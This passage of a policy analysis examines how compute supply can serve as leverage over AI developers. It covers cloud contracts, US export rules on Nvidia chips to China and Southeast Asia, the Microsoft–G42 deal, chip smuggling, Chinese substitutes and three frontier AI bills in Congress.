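Cloud companies can put safety conditions in their contracts. Microsoft's general terms already require customers to keep humans in charge of AI systems. Its 2025 agreement with OpenAI also mentioned safety, but as a limit on Microsoft. The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI might build after reaching artificial general intelligence, subject to suitable safeguards. To influence how a developer trains its models, a contract would have to specify which tests the developer must pass before receiving more computing capacity, and who decides whether it has passed.

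A cloud company would be a poor choice for that second job. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers are also competitors, which could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders. If Google withheld chips because Claude had failed a safety test, Google's own models would gain an advantage, so Anthropic would have good reason to question the motive. An independent evaluator could make the decision more credible, but Google would still lose revenue by withholding the chips.

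### What the United States asks of Chinese buyers

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for approval.

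| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No military or weapons use, directly or by remote access | Use by the armed forces or weapons makers | The exporter's confirmation and the buyer's customer checks |
| A list of remote users in China and seven other places | Hidden customers | Information from the buyer |
| No transfer of trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission | Diversion of finished models | A commitment that the exporter verifies, if necessary through the buyer |
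| Physical security at the data centre | Theft or unauthorized access | A description in the application |
| An American laboratory tests samples from each shipment | Export of chips more powerful than declared | Test results before export |
| Exports of each chip limited to half of American sales, measured in computing power | Shortages in the United States and loss of its lead | Sales figures |

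The laboratory tests and sales figures give BIS solid evidence before the chips leave. Most of the other conditions depend on what happens afterwards in a Chinese data centre, and much of the information about that comes from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. But the rule does not station anybody at the data centre, whereas the licence for Intourist's computers would have put someone on site.

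None of these conditions requires a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or keep a model under human control. The rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, comes closest. But it restricts who receives the model, and a developer could comply while releasing a carelessly made product to approved customers.

The American government also had a financial reason to approve sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

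*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that H200 shipments to China were still negligible in July, despite a growing number of licensed buyers, and that both governments were scrutinizing the trade. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, more than twice as many as the example run needed.

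On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Chips outside China

Two days later, the American rule on data centres abroad that rent "significant" computing to Chinese companies took effect. Morrison Foerster puts the licensing threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. In 90 days, these could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the run in the earlier example.

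The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work among several connected buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after buying its chips. Operators that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

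BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their export status. It could therefore threaten a government that has little interest in policing its own data centres, much as Washington put pressure on France over South Korea's reprocessing plant.

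BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. The rule tries to prevent this misuse by denying computing to a group of customers, but it does nothing to make the customers who still get chips more careful.

### Checking where a chip is

An exporter could check a chip's location without sending an inspector. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server was in Kuala Lumpur, the chip could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Someone who extracted the key could still fake the reply.

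The January rule does not require such a check. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips. The checks would be most useful in countries such as Malaysia, where the main worry is that someone will move the chips to China. They would help less with chips sold legally to China, because a method accurate to hundreds of kilometres cannot distinguish an approved data centre from a military one in the same city. They also would not detect a Chinese company using chips in Malaysia over the internet.

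### Microsoft and G42

The most ambitious attempt to combine these kinds of leverage involved G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the Emirati government. American officials worried that G42's business links with China could give Chinese companies access to American technology. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

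In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible development of AI.

The deal gave Microsoft both information and leverage. It could see how much of its cloud G42 used, and Smith could ask questions as a director. Microsoft could also withhold cloud services, while Washington could refuse export licences for the chips behind them. To get American technology, G42 turned away from Chinese suppliers it had been using, which is good evidence of leverage. But that change concerned the diversion of technology and which country G42 sided with, rather than AI safety. In its announcement, Microsoft promised responsible AI but didn't say what G42 would have to do differently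 when it trained a model, so it is hard to tell whether that promise changed anything.

The US government has since given up much of its part of this arrangement. In November 2025 it approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that in July 2026 the US lifted the licence requirement on AI chips for the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

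The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment there. As with South Korea's request to enrich uranium, the buyer's value as an ally and investor influenced the terms of supply. The United States could still revoke the exemption, but that would be much more serious than delaying a single licence. The November rule did not treat Saudi Arabia the same way. It restored licence requirements for a group of countries that has long included Saudi Arabia.

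### Smuggling

Despite the controls, many AI chips have probably reached China without a licence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can observe so little of the trade. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

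A much larger case concerns Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told Congress that he had not known of any diversion through Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on an earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia sent to the company.

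Even an honest count could have shown only that the chips were in the right building on the day of the visit, not who was using them remotely. Nvidia also had reason to trust a customer that was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, just as IBM had reason not to accuse Intourist.

### Chinese chips as substitutes

Chinese companies can already replace some American computing hardware, though less efficiently. In April 2025 Huawei introduced a system that linked 384 of its own AI chips. It could perform roughly 300 million billion operations a second, compared with about 180 million billion for Nvidia's leading system, which used 72 chips. But Huawei's system needed about four times as much electricity, and each of its chips performed less than a third as many operations a second as an Nvidia chip.

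A government with plenty of electricity can accept that inefficiency. Manufacturing enough chips is harder, because export controls deny Chinese factories the most advanced machines for making them. Developers also have to adapt their software. Losing access to Nvidia chips would therefore probably slow a Chinese developer down, but might not force it to stop.

China's government has encouraged the switch to domestic chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American restrictions are therefore not the only reason Chinese companies buy domestic chips, which complicates the usual argument about substitutes.

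### Using the leverage now or keeping it

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in *Issues* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, argues that Chinese companies have used American clouds to reach chips they could not buy. It warns that each day of delay in responding risks helping China develop dangerous capabilities, and calls for cloud companies to verify their customers and report to the government. It argues against critics who fear surveillance that banks already do this and that the government would not see what customers store or compute.

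Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, opposed a ban on renting these chips to China. They warned that a ban would reduce American companies' market share, push China to develop its own capabilities and send other customers to less regulated countries. They preferred to bar particular organizations of concern and keep the rest as customers, whom the United States could cut off if a serious danger appeared. They expected the United States to discover such dangers first because American developers were ahead.

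The plan to hold a compute cut-off in reserve would preserve leverage for an emergency, but a cut-off cannot undo a finished training run, because the developer can keep a copy of the model and run it on other chips. A government would therefore have to recognize the danger before training ended. Acting sooner avoids this problem but gives customers less reason to stay dependent on the supplier.

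Huang made a commercial argument for keeping customers. Technopolis News quotes him as saying in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He had an obvious interest in selling there, but his company's retreat does leave more room for Huawei.

By late 2026, Heim and Egan's case for restraint had weakened for China. The United States had banned chips, allowed some, and then restricted rented computing, so a Chinese company could hardly count on steady supply in return for good behaviour. Beijing also wanted substitutes whether or not supply was steady. The argument remains stronger for countries that have not yet decided whose chips to buy. Brazil or Indonesia might accept conditions on use if supply was dependable, but might look elsewhere if American rules kept changing.

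### Three bills in Congress

A law could fix some of the weaknesses of private contracts. If a developer gets a third of its computing from each of three cloud providers and one suspends service, it keeps the other two-thirds. A law ordering all three to stop would cut off all of its computing, and no provider would lose the business to a rival. A regulator would also issue the order, so a supplier that competes with the developer would not have to judge the developer's safety.

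By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' main provisions.

| Bill | Who would evaluate the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for unintended harm |
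| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |

The comparison describes duties for developers and powers for the government, but no duties for compute providers. The original FRONTIER Act took the same approach in July, requiring audits, incident reports and risk assessments depending on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

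Regulating developers directly makes sense when they are in the United States. A court can order an American company to stop training a model, so the government does not need a cloud provider like Amazon to threaten it. Evaluators inside the company could also see test results that a cloud provider cannot. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, though most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

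Providers could still help the government check what developers report. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models, which could include computing. Cloud companies' records could show whether a developer had exceeded such a limit, even if its own reports were false. If a developer leases its own data centre, the regulator would need the landlord's records. Anthropic's partners will manage its leased data centres, so they could provide usage records and cut off the power.

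Foreign developers are harder to reach through an American court, but Congress has considered imposing a duty on cloud companies. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet, and the Senate was considering it in spring 2026. Issues argues that cloud companies would have to check their customers thoroughly to comply. Like the November rule, the Act is meant to keep American computing away from particular users. A foreign developer that passed the checks could rent the chips without having to show that it had tested its model.
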